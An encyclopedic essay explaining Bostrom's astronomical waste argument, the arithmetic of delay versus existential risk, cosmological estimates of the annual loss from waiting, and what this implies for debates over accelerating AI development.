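# Astronomical waste and whether it supports accelerating AI development

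## The argument and the dispute over its lesson

Astronomical waste is the value lost when delays in settling space leave the resources of the reachable universe unused. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. Bostrom argued that even a one-second delay prevents an enormous number of possible happy lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by how much wellbeing they bring about, should put safety before speed. Some accelerationists (people who hold that AI development should go faster, or that nobody should slow it) accept that delay causes this loss but conclude that speed comes first. They disagree with Bostrom about ethics and forecasts about AI, though some of the disagreement arises because people use "astronomical waste" for two different losses.

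### The four steps of the 2003 paper

Bostrom opens by remarking that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". Stars release energy whether or not anyone uses it, and once that energy has dissipated it cannot be recovered. An advanced civilisation could have used it to support people, either biological people around other stars or minds running on computers. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, which counts only biological people, is that each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives.

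This is an opportunity cost, the good that someone gives up by not putting a resource to its best available use. The owner of an empty block of flats pays nobody for leaving it empty but loses a year's rent for each year it stands vacant, and finding tenants later does not recover that rent.

Nobody exists who misses the lives that unused starlight could have supported, so whether their absence is a loss that matters is an ethical question. The second step of the argument therefore needs a view about the value of creating people, and Bostrom mainly has total utilitarianism in mind. On this view, we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. The utilitarianism.net chapter *Population Ethics* calculates this sum by multiplying the number of people by their average wellbeing. Ten million people at a level of 8 total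 80 million, and twenty million people at a level of 5 total 100 million, so a total utilitarian prefers the larger, less happy population. By the same arithmetic, every happy life that could have existed but does not leaves the total lower than it could have been.

Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that present lives usually are, and a civilisation able to travel between the stars could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. But if the lives were bad on balance, delay would be a benefit. The argument depends much less on the utilitarian account of what makes a life go well. Bostrom argues that someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure will also see a vast loss, so long as value adds up across people and does not shrink merely because it comes later.

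Given all this, bringing settlement forward by one second seems to do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom states but rejects the tempting conclusion that utilitarians therefore have an argument for developing technology as urgently as possible. His reason for rejecting it is the third step of the argument.

Humanity might settle space late, or it might never settle space. An existential risk is a risk of destroying Earth-originating intelligent life or of permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. Because the definition includes curtailed potential, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. A war that killed half of humanity would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

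Bostrom compares a certain delay with an uncertain disaster using expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the block of flats will stand for 100 years and earn one unit of rent a year, but faulty wiring gives it a 10 percent chance of burning down on the day the tenants move in. Opening today has an expected value of 90. If the owner can spend a year on rewiring to cut the chance of fire to 8 percent, the expected value is 0.92 × 99, or about 91, and waiting is worthwhile. If the same rewiring takes five years, the expected value falls to about 87, and the owner should open now. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much risk the delay removes and what share of the building's life it uses up.

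Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could plausibly shift the date of settlement by only years or decades, so Bostrom argues that such a delay would lose a minute share of the future's potential value. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that total utilitarians can follow the simpler rule of minimising existential risk instead of maximising expected wellbeing.

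The fourth step switches to a person-affecting view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so we have no general reason to create additional happy people. A couple would have no reason to conceive for the sake of the child's future happiness, although once a child is on the way, its happiness counts like anyone else's. Bostrom adds in a footnote that in practice the view leaves out most of the future. Any large change in the course of events alters which sperm fertilises which egg, so two policies lead to two different sets of future people. Hardly anyone in either set is better or worse off for the choice between the policies, so the effects that matter on this view are mainly those on people alive now.

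For existing people, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. In 2003, Bostrom estimated this loss at an average of about 40 years for each of some six billion people, a catastrophe he placed on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. If this were the only consideration, a person-affecting utilitarian could not easily decide where to direct effort.

Given how badly people forecast technology, Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy the settled universe below about 1 percent. They might get there through a breakthrough against ageing, or through a "singularity", a sudden runaway advance in technology. If extra years and greater mental powers do not quickly lose their value to the person who has them, even a small chance of billions of years of excellent life is worth a great deal. But people can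 take that chance only if they are still alive when the technology arrives, and some die each year. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh speed against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everybody. Bostrom's abstract calls this a "modified version" of the safety conclusion, which understates how much it differs from his view that the total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

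### Why a paper about space bears on AI

The 2003 paper is about technological development in general. It touches on AI only in its larger estimates, which include minds run on computers, and in its last section, which mentions a possible singularity. Bostrom connected AI to faster technological development the same year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. Such a system would do research better than people can, so it would probably quickly develop whatever technologies we can already foresee. Bostrom's list of these includes the end of ageing and space travel by von Neumann probes, spacecraft that reproduce themselves as they spread between the stars.

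If that is right, the date of superintelligence largely determines when space settlement can begin, and reaching superintelligence a year earlier would let settlement begin about a year earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same connection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, and they list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that would follow. The connection is still a forecast. If energy or heavy industry turned out to limit settlement, reaching superintelligence a year earlier would bring settlement forward by less than a year.

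Superintelligence might also be the reason that the value never arrives. Bostrom imagined programmers who make a mistake in designing its goals and end up with a machine devoted to manufacturing paperclips, which converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He worried as well about a system built to serve only its makers, and about a "false utopia" that looks desirable but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. In the paperclip case something does settle space, and the resources do not go unused in the literal sense. What is missing, on Bostrom's telling, is anything worth having, and the outcome belongs under the second half of the definition of existential risk. (Some accelerationists reply that AI successors could have valuable lives of their own, which would make replacement by AI a much smaller loss on the cosmic scale.)

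A superintelligence that worked as intended could protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom's example was advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first might remove the danger from nanotechnology. He therefore judged that overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

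In a single year, Bostrom told utilitarians to put safety before speed and suggested that superintelligence should come soon. The two positions are consistent, because his AI paper argues for haste as a way to lower existential risk and doesn't appeal to unused starlight. A person could accept that argument while thinking that the loss from a few years' delay in settling space is negligible, or could think the loss is serious but believe that haste makes catastrophe more likely. Arguments for faster AI often conflate the two considerations, though they depend on quite different evidence. Cosmology is relevant to how much is lost through delay, while whether haste lowers risk depends on how AI safety research progresses and what else might go wrong in the meantime.

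### One phrase, two losses

Bostrom's subtitle is *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, and by astronomical waste he meant the value lost by settling space late. Many later writers use the phrase for the value lost by never settling it, as the editors of the topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, point out. Their examples include Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal, who wrote in 2019 that extinction would itself be an "astronomical waste". For the loss from extinction, the editors suggest "astronomical stakes", the title of a talk that Bostrom gave in 2015. Other definitions fit both meanings. LessWrong's *Astronomical waste* entry defines the term as the opportunities we lose "by not colonizing the universe", which could mean settling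 it late or never settling it.

Two people can agree that astronomical waste is the most important consideration and still favor opposite policies, depending on which loss they mean. The loss from extinction sounds like a reason for care, while the loss from each year's delay sounds like a reason to hurry, and another EA Forum topic page records people using it as one.

The dispute sometimes also involves a third loss, the deaths of people alive today before better medicine reaches them. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster AI mainly for its benefits to these people. He summarises Bostrom's argument as a comparison between billions of lives that faster technology might save and the far larger number that preventing extinction would save, and he objects to settling policy by "inserting astronomically large numbers into one side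 of the equation". But Bostrom's 2003 paper has astronomical numbers on both sides. Bostrom grants that each second of delay loses trillions of potential lives, and he reaches his answer by comparing a short delay with the immense duration of the future that extinction would end. The loss that concerns Barnett is much closer to the one in Bostrom's person-affecting section. This correction does not answer Barnett's other objections, about how far anyone can predict the distant future and whether AI would carry civilisation on.

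In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the deaths of people now living. The paper adopts a person-affecting perspective and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. This finding is compatible with the 2003 paper, which considers timing from an impersonal point of view that counts everybody who might ever exist. A footnote restates the older result that very long delays can in theory be best from that point of view if they lower existential risk. In a note posted with the 2026 paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse the impersonal case too but set it aside for length.

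From here on, astronomical waste has only Bostrom's original meaning, the value lost by delaying use of the universe's resources. It excludes the value that extinction would destroy and the deaths of present people while they wait. The question is which assumptions would make this loss from delay justify faster AI development. Counting the lives lost per second does not settle this, because the same large numbers appear in the value of surviving. The quantity to compare with a change in risk is the fraction of the future's expected value lost by delaying one year, called here the annual loss from waiting, or λ. For the block of flats with a century of use ahead of it, λ was 1 percent, large enough that five years of rewiring lost more value than the added safety gained. For the reachable universe, λ depends on how fast its resources are being lost compared with how much will remain.

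## How the cost of delay is estimated

The best-known estimates of the cost of delay count lives. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains our own, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He then estimates how many people those stars could support, with separate figures for minds running on computers and for biological people.

### Counting lives per second

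For digital minds, Bostrom imagines a planet-sized computer at each star performing 10⁴² operations per second. He assumes a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. For biological people, he supposes that ten billion could live around an average star. The rest of the estimate follows by arithmetic if we assume a life lasts a century, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds.

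| Step | Digital minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once (× 10¹³ stars) | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second (÷ 3.2 × 10⁹) | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

Bostrom rounds the digital result up to 10²⁹ lives per second and gives the biological one as more than 10¹³.

The number of stars is the best-supported input because astronomers can estimate it from observation. The estimate that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and depends on advanced molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built. The 10¹⁷ is a rough figure from the 1990s for the brain's processing power, and it's a guess that a computer matching that figure could reproduce a mind. Whether such a mind would matter morally is a separate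 question. Bostrom also assumes that simulating the minds' surroundings would require little extra computation. The figure of ten billion people per star is a supposition.

The digital estimate requires less energy efficiency than its size might suggest. A star as bright as the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 40 watts for each of 10²⁵ minds. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so computers around such a star would need to be about as energy-efficient as brains. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, and computers around them would need to be more efficient.

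An earlier paper, *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, gives a much larger figure of 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century. Ćirković estimated how much information could have been processed using the energy in the supercluster's wasted starlight. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower when the computer is colder, and he assumed computers nearly as cold as deep space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At 10 percent efficiency, a century of light from 10¹² suns would supply enough energy to process about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He converted this to lives by dividing it by 10²³ bits per person, the physicist Freeman Dyson's measure of human complexity.

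Ćirković called this estimate conservative, partly because stars are not the only source of waste. Bostrom quoted it as at least 10⁴⁶ but set it aside, because he wanted a lower bound and no known technology comes close to using the lost energy that efficiently. Dividing by 10²³ bits also looks wrong. A human body giving off 100 watts at room temperature produces that much entropy every few seconds, so Ćirković's result is closer to a count of moments of human life than of whole lives. Correcting for this would lower his total to between 10³⁷ and 10³⁸ per century, slightly below Bostrom's digital figure.

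### What a year of delay physically removes

In these counts, a year of delay removes a year of use from the beginning and leaves the end date unchanged. This is correct for starlight. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of delay wastes about one five-billionth of its remaining light. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so the share they lose each year is hundreds of times smaller.

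Starlight may also be a minor part of the energy a civilisation could use. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light, so a civilisation that could use this process would get far more energy from a star's material than the star would ever emit. If so, the starlight lost before the civilisation arrived would hardly matter.

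A civilisation that delays expanding into space would lose whole galaxies, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. A ship or light signal sent towards a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that widens as it travels, and if the galaxy is too far away, it never arrives. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years for a signal that leaves today. He calls everything within it the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

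The limit moves inwards by about one light year each year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, a small fractional cut in the radius removes three times that fraction of the volume:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

Ord rounds the annual loss of reachable volume to one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Waiting 50 million years would lose about 1 percent of the volume, and waiting a billion years would lose about a fifth of the galaxies. After roughly 150 billion years we could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies (including our own) that gravity holds together despite the expansion of the universe.

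Slower ships hardly alter these fractions. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can travel a tenth as far as light can, and so reach only a thousandth of the matter, but each year of delay still shrinks the sphere it can reach by the same proportion. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light. Below that, the arrangement of nearby galaxies starts to matter.

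Arriving at a galaxy a few million years late would make almost no difference to a civilisation that planned to wait much longer before using the galaxy's energy. A civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as possible might choose to wait. In about 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be a trillionth of what it is now, and if temperature limits computing, the same energy will then support a trillion times as much computation. Ord notes that some physicists dispute this strategy and that hardware may never work at such temperatures. If the strategy did work, the number of possible lives would rise enormously.

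### If dark energy is fading

Ord's fraction relies on ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, which assumes that the dark energy accelerating the universe's expansion is constant. (Λ stands for that constant and is unrelated to λ, the annual loss from waiting.) In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey mapping almost 50 million galaxies, cast doubt on this assumption with an analysis suggesting that dark energy is weakening.

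Cosmologists disagree about whether dark energy is fading. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is very convinced by the result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is not, even though the team puts the odds of a fluke at one in 50,000. *ΛCDM* (2025) gives the strength of the evidence as three to four standard deviations when the team combines its measurements with other data. It also notes that the fitted model is strange, because dark energy appears suddenly and then disappears, and we happen to live shortly afterwards. In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the acceleration continues, which is compatible with the acceleration getting weaker.

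If dark energy faded enough for the expansion of the universe to stop accelerating for good, expansion would put no galaxy permanently out of our reach, and this part of the annual loss would fall towards zero. Matter would probably still decay before a civilisation reached the most distant galaxies.

The expansion might instead reverse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) examines one model of changing dark energy and finds that, with the model's best-fitting values, the universe collapses at an age of 33 billion years. It is now 13.8 billion years old, so about 19 billion years would remain, and a one-year delay would lose one part in 19 billion of that time. A civilisation still spreading when the end came would also lose territory by starting late. The volume it holds grows roughly with the cube of the time since it set out, and the total use it gets from that volume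 grows with the fourth power. Each year of delay would then lose about 4 ÷ 19 billion, or one part in five billion, of that total use, which is close to Ord's figure for a universe that expands forever.

λ could be much higher if dark energy instead grows stronger. Space could then expand so fast that it would tear apart galaxies, and eventually atoms, within a finite time. The sooner this happened, the larger the share of the future each year would be. Ord says the data have not ruled out this "Big Rip".

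### Other civilisations

The estimates so far assume that the galaxies would otherwise stay empty. Bostrom limited his count to one supercluster partly because he could be less sure that no one else would reach a larger region before us. Ćirković likewise assumed that humanity was the first technological civilisation in the supercluster.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate how much room we have to expand into space. They model "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and keep it until another such civilisation displaces them. Based on when humans appeared, they argue that grabby civilisations probably exist, even though we see none.

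Suppose life has to get through several very unlikely steps before producing a civilisation. The chance that a planet completes *n* such steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps (the middle estimate), twice the time gives 64 times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun. Most civilisations should therefore arise far in the future, around long-lived stars, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. We would not look early if grabby civilisations, which spread and change the regions they occupy, were going to fill the universe fairly soon, because they would leave no empty space where new civilisations could arise. On this account, they must also be spreading at a large fraction of the speed of light, or we would probably have seen the regions they have changed.

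After fitting the model to this evidence, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates assume that our own date is typical of when grabby civilisations begin, and that life can develop around small, long-lived stars. If life almost never develops there, humanity is not so early, and there is much less reason to infer a crowded universe.

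A share of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies is between one part in 200,000 and one part in 700 of Ord's 20 billion. If our share is that small, fewer lives are at stake in our future, but arriving early matters more because a rival can take galaxies we are slow to reach. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers how a civilisation should spread if it wants to pre-empt others, including a breakaway part of itself.

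The effect on λ follows from simple geometry. Suppose we and a neighbour expand towards each other at the same speed and would meet in *T* years, giving our territory a radius of *T* years' travel. If we start a year late, the neighbour covers half of the ground we would have covered in that year, and the border moves towards us by half a year's travel. The radius shrinks by a fraction 0.5 ÷ *T* and the volume by three times as much, or 1.5 ÷ *T*. With Hanson and colleagues' range for the meeting time, the annual loss is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion, about four to forty times Ord's figure. At the highest rate of loss, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify little more than one million years of delay, compared with Bostrom's ten million.

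For λ to reach one in a million, the meeting would have to be only 1.5 million years away. A rival expanding at nearly the speed of light would then have to start about three million light years from us, not much farther than the Andromeda galaxy. Hanson and colleagues expect grabby civilisations to be much farther apart.

Even the smaller increase may not count as astronomical waste, since galaxies that another civilisation settles are still used. A total utilitarian counts the wellbeing of aliens too, and would regret losing a galaxy to them only to the extent that we would have made better use of it. Competition raises λ by the full amount only for someone who thinks aliens' use of their galaxies has no value.

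### Many lives, a small fraction

Bostrom estimates that each year of delay loses 10³⁶ digital lives. If a civilisation could use the supercluster for five billion years, it would support 5 × 10⁴⁵ such lives, so a year's delay would lose one part in five billion of them. The fraction is the same for biological people, with 10²¹ lives lost out of 5 × 10³⁰. The speculative inputs, such as the processing power of a brain and the number of people around a star, cancel because they affect the loss and the total equally. The fraction lost per year, λ, depends instead on how long the resources last, how fast they recede and who else is trying to reach them. These are uncertain by factors of ten or a hundred, whereas Bostrom's two life counts differ by a factor of 10¹⁵.

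Ćirković and Ord start from the same physics but disagree about how urgent colonisation is, because they measure the loss from delay differently. Ćirković imagines a civilisation that gives up its leisurely plans when it discovers that its universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and he concludes that colonisation should start early. Ord sees little reason to rush. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that what matters is the "relative reduction in our potential". A loss of one part in five billion is equivalent to about half a second of an eighty-year life.

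## Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Bostrom argues for safety by comparing the loss from a delay, one part in a billion of the future's value each year, with the reduction in existential risk that the delay might make possible. If waiting gained nothing, even that small loss would be a reason to hurry.

### The break-even delay

Suppose a surviving civilisation would produce the same value in each of the next *T* years, until the stars burn out or something else beyond its control ends it. Starting *d* years late loses *d* ÷ *T* of that value. Suppose also that people use the delay to cut existential risk by Δ*p*, where a fall from 10 percent to 9 percent is a Δ*p* of 0.01. They gain a share Δ*p* of the whole future. The gain and the loss are equal when

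*d* = Δ*p* × *T*

This *d* is the break-even delay, the longest delay worth accepting for that cut in risk. If *T* is a billion years, a one-percentage-point cut is worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

Bostrom gives his figure of "over 10 million years" without showing a calculation. Since galaxies last for billions of years, a *T* of one billion is cautious. The exact answer is also somewhat higher than the simple formula gives, because a late start costs nothing if civilisation does not survive. If *p* is the chance of survival without the delay, starting now has an expected value of *p* × *T*, while waiting has an expected value of (*p* + Δ*p*) × (*T* − *d*). These are equal when

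*d* = *T* × Δ*p* ÷ (*p* + Δ*p*)

If the chance of survival is 80 percent, raising it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 12 million years. If the chance is only 10 percent, the same gain is worth about 91 million years, because it is a much larger proportional increase. Pessimists about survival should therefore accept longer delays than optimists for the same cut in risk. For the block of flats, where rewiring raised the chance of survival from 90 to 92 percent, the break-even delay is a little over two years, so one year of rewiring was worthwhile and five years were not.

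To drop the assumption that every year has equal value, we can replace 1 ÷ *T* with λ, the annual loss from waiting:

break-even delay ≈ Δ*p* ÷ λ

If a civilisation grew with the cube of time until an outside event ended it, as in the collapsing universe, λ would be 4 ÷ *T*, and Bostrom's 10 million years would fall to 2.5 million. Ord derives roughly the same rule from a more general model in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

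| Assumption about the future | λ | Delay worth one percentage point | Cut in risk that justifies ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies slowly move out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million |
| Equal value for a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
| A rival civilisation arrives in 200 million years | 1 in 130 million | 1.3 million years | 1 in 13 million |
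| Equal value for a million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Equal value for a century | 1 in 100 | 1 year | 1 in 10 |

Further assumptions about ethics or AI can change the result only by changing λ or Δ*p*. Giving less weight to distant generations raises λ, while doubting that researchers would use extra time well lowers the estimate of Δ*p*. If delay makes catastrophe more likely, Δ*p* is negative and no delay is worthwhile.

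### What would justify ten years

Nobody is proposing to wait 10 million years, but the same reasoning applies to shorter delays. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of its value. The delay is worth it if it reduces existential risk by more than one in 100 million.

That is a very small change compared with estimates of existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) describes estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century as fairly typical among those who have studied the question, though he adds that they rely heavily on subjective judgment. Reducing a 10 percent risk by one ten-millionth of its size would justify the ten-year delay. Bostrom also cites the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year in its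 calculations. At that rate, the risk of extinction in any five-minute period is about one in 100 million.

No forecaster can estimate existential risk to the nearest one in 100 million, so in practice a total utilitarian deciding on a ten-year delay only has to judge whether it would lower or raise existential risk. A delay that raised the risk by one in a million would be a mistake, and the starlight wasted during the delay would account for only about 1 percent of the harm.

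The same arithmetic leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that a disaster that kills almost everyone can be less bad than a small increase in extinction risk, provided humanity recovers. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, since only the second ends civilisation's history. If the survivors of the first war needed 10,000 years to recover, the delay would reduce the total value of a billion-year future by one part in 100,000. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to extinction risk would lose more. Anyone who finds that ranking unacceptable has a reason to doubt total utilitarianism, but not a reason to favour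 speed, since the ranking depends on long delays losing so little value.

### Why larger numbers do not favour speed

The break-even delay, like λ, doesn't depend on the number of lives per star. On Bostrom's estimate for digital minds, a ten-year delay loses about 10³⁷ lives, while reducing risk by one percentage point saves about 10⁴³ lives over a billion years, a million times as many. The ratio is the same for biological people.

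If each star could support a thousand times more people than previously estimated, the waste would be a thousand times larger, but the break-even delay would stay the same. If the total is larger because the future is longer, the case for speed is weaker, because each year is a smaller share of the whole. A new estimate would strengthen the case for speed only if it showed that the value is concentrated in resources that will soon be lost.

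The size of the numbers does matter in comparing existential risk reduction with ordinary good works. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom starts with a future confined to Earth, where a billion people live at any one time for a billion years. That gives about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a programme that saves a million people. This comparison counts the long-term future on only one side, which is the kind of argument Barnett objects to.

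### From expected value to maxipok

Bostrom's 2003 maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", works as a shortcut for delays of years or decades, but it is too strong as a strict rule. It assumes that any change in the chance of eventual settlement, however small, outweighs any change in its date. If the future would last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one in a billion is worth one year of delay, so a utilitarian should refuse to wait ten years for it. The shortcut works because such exceptions involve changes in risk too small for anyone to detect. It would fail for a civilisation that could remove a final one percent of risk by waiting 100 million years, since the wait would lose ten percent of the future.

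Bostrom's 2013 version of the rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction entirely, the worst case is always imminent extinction, so a follower of maximin ought to spend the remaining time enjoying themselves. A follower of maxipok would still try to make extinction less likely.

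An outcome can be OK in this sense even if it arrives very late. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. A civilisation that starts on one planet and cannot travel faster than light would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually obtain. How efficiently it uses those resources later therefore matters far more than what it produces in its first few million years. He thinks present generations should focus on getting the initial arrangements right.

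### When delay becomes permanent

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation as well as premature extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. Humanity therefore could not follow maxipok by banning every dangerous technology and living quietly on Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. The definition also includes two ways of failing after maturity. In "flawed realization", humanity acquires the technology but can never put it to good use, perhaps because unconscious machines have replaced conscious beings. In "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

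Humanity might stagnate because civilisation collapses and never recovers, because progress levels off far below maturity, or because collapse and recovery repeat until humanity dies out. Bostrom finds reasons to doubt each of these. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild eventually, so a permanent collapse would need some further cause, such as the loss of a resource essential to recovery. Progress seems unlikely to level off while technology is changing quickly, although a stable world government, kept in power partly by surveillance, might block further change. Repeated collapse would need a cause that destroys civilisation each time without killing everyone, and that survivors never learn to prevent. The longer the period we consider, the less likely humanity is to stay in the narrow range between extinction and maturity.

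The category matters for any proposal to slow technology because the formula treats temporary and permanent delays differently. Each year of a temporary delay is a loss of λ, while any chance that the delay becomes permanent reduces Δ*p*. If a ten-year pause removed two percentage points of other existential risk but had a 3 percent chance of never ending, it would raise existential risk by about one point overall. Ten years of unused starlight would be a trivial loss by comparison. Bostrom includes this danger in his 2026 list of ways an AI pause could go wrong, warning that a brief moratorium might turn into a "de facto permaban". But a ban that lasted a thousand years and then lapsed would still be temporary. It would lose one millionth of a billion-year future, so total utilitarians should worry about it mainly if it made some lasting catastrophe more likely.

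Maxipok can also favour going faster. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or in space for a long time, but one that hovers will crash when its fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel quickly and escape Earth's gravity. If humanity's present condition is similarly unstable, some kinds of technological progress may be urgent. But acquiring some technologies before the wisdom and international coordination to manage them might make disaster inevitable. Bostrom therefore doesn't conclude that the fastest route is the safest, and his analogy supports speed only where speed lowers existential risk.

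### Beckstead's correction

Bostrom compared reducing existential risk with hastening development and concluded that reducing risk matters more. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that this does not make existential risk the most important thing to work on. He argued that people might also improve the long-term future through smaller changes that do not prevent an existential catastrophe, and that Bostrom had not shown this work does less good than reducing existential risk.

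Beckstead calls a lasting change in how the future unfolds a "trajectory change". If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so his work mostly made electric light available sooner. The men who wrote the US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written something else, and it has been hard to change since. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but a modest improvement in the values or institutions that later generations inherit could also be one. Beckstead therefore concludes that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions are likely to change humanity's trajectory. He thinks this favours broad efforts, such as improving education and political systems, more than Bostrom's followers had assumed, because nobody can predict which small changes will last.

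Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his post. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility". Permanent confinement to a very poor state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He granted that the concept is less useful if futures vary continuously from bad to good, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. He also pointed out that maxipok has never required direct methods, so a person could follow it by improving education.

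Their disagreement is largely about how often a surviving civilisation would end up with a middling future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this could easily happen. For instance, different groups might divide up space and some might use their share well and others badly, so the future could have almost any fraction of its possible value. To show what maxipok would miss, the paper imagines a choice about whether to form a strong world government. Without one, there is a 1 percent chance that terrorists with biological weapons kill everyone. The government would remove that risk but make the future 5 percent worse for as long as it lasts. Forming it yields 95 percent of the potential value and refusing it yields an expected 99 percent, yet a follower of maxipok would form it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post presenting the argument, replied that the paper attacks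 a stronger principle than many supporters held, and would have wanted practical guidance on finding better options before giving up the rule. That is a fair point about maxipok as a rule of thumb, but the world government case shows that the rule can give the wrong answer.

Accelerationists might hope to benefit from this correction, since it removes existential risk from its position as the only thing that matters. But a lasting improvement outweighs delay for the same reason that survival does. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the value of an action into two parts:

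gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript *x* marks the action and 0 marks what would happen without it. Maxipok concerns only the first part. Delay and lasting improvements both belong in the second, where each year of delay reduces *K* by a fraction λ. Waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it left existential risk unchanged but made a billion-year future better by more than one part in 100 million. A 1 percent improvement would be worth about 10 million years of delay, as would a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk when survival is likely.

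A lasting improvement may also matter to people who don't consider delay a loss. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, a later Global Priorities Project post by Beckstead, argues that improving the quality of life of a given number of future people matters in proportion to that number. Someone can accept this without thinking it important to create additional people. Settling space sooner mainly adds people, so that person could care a great deal about humanity's trajectory but very little about how soon space is settled.

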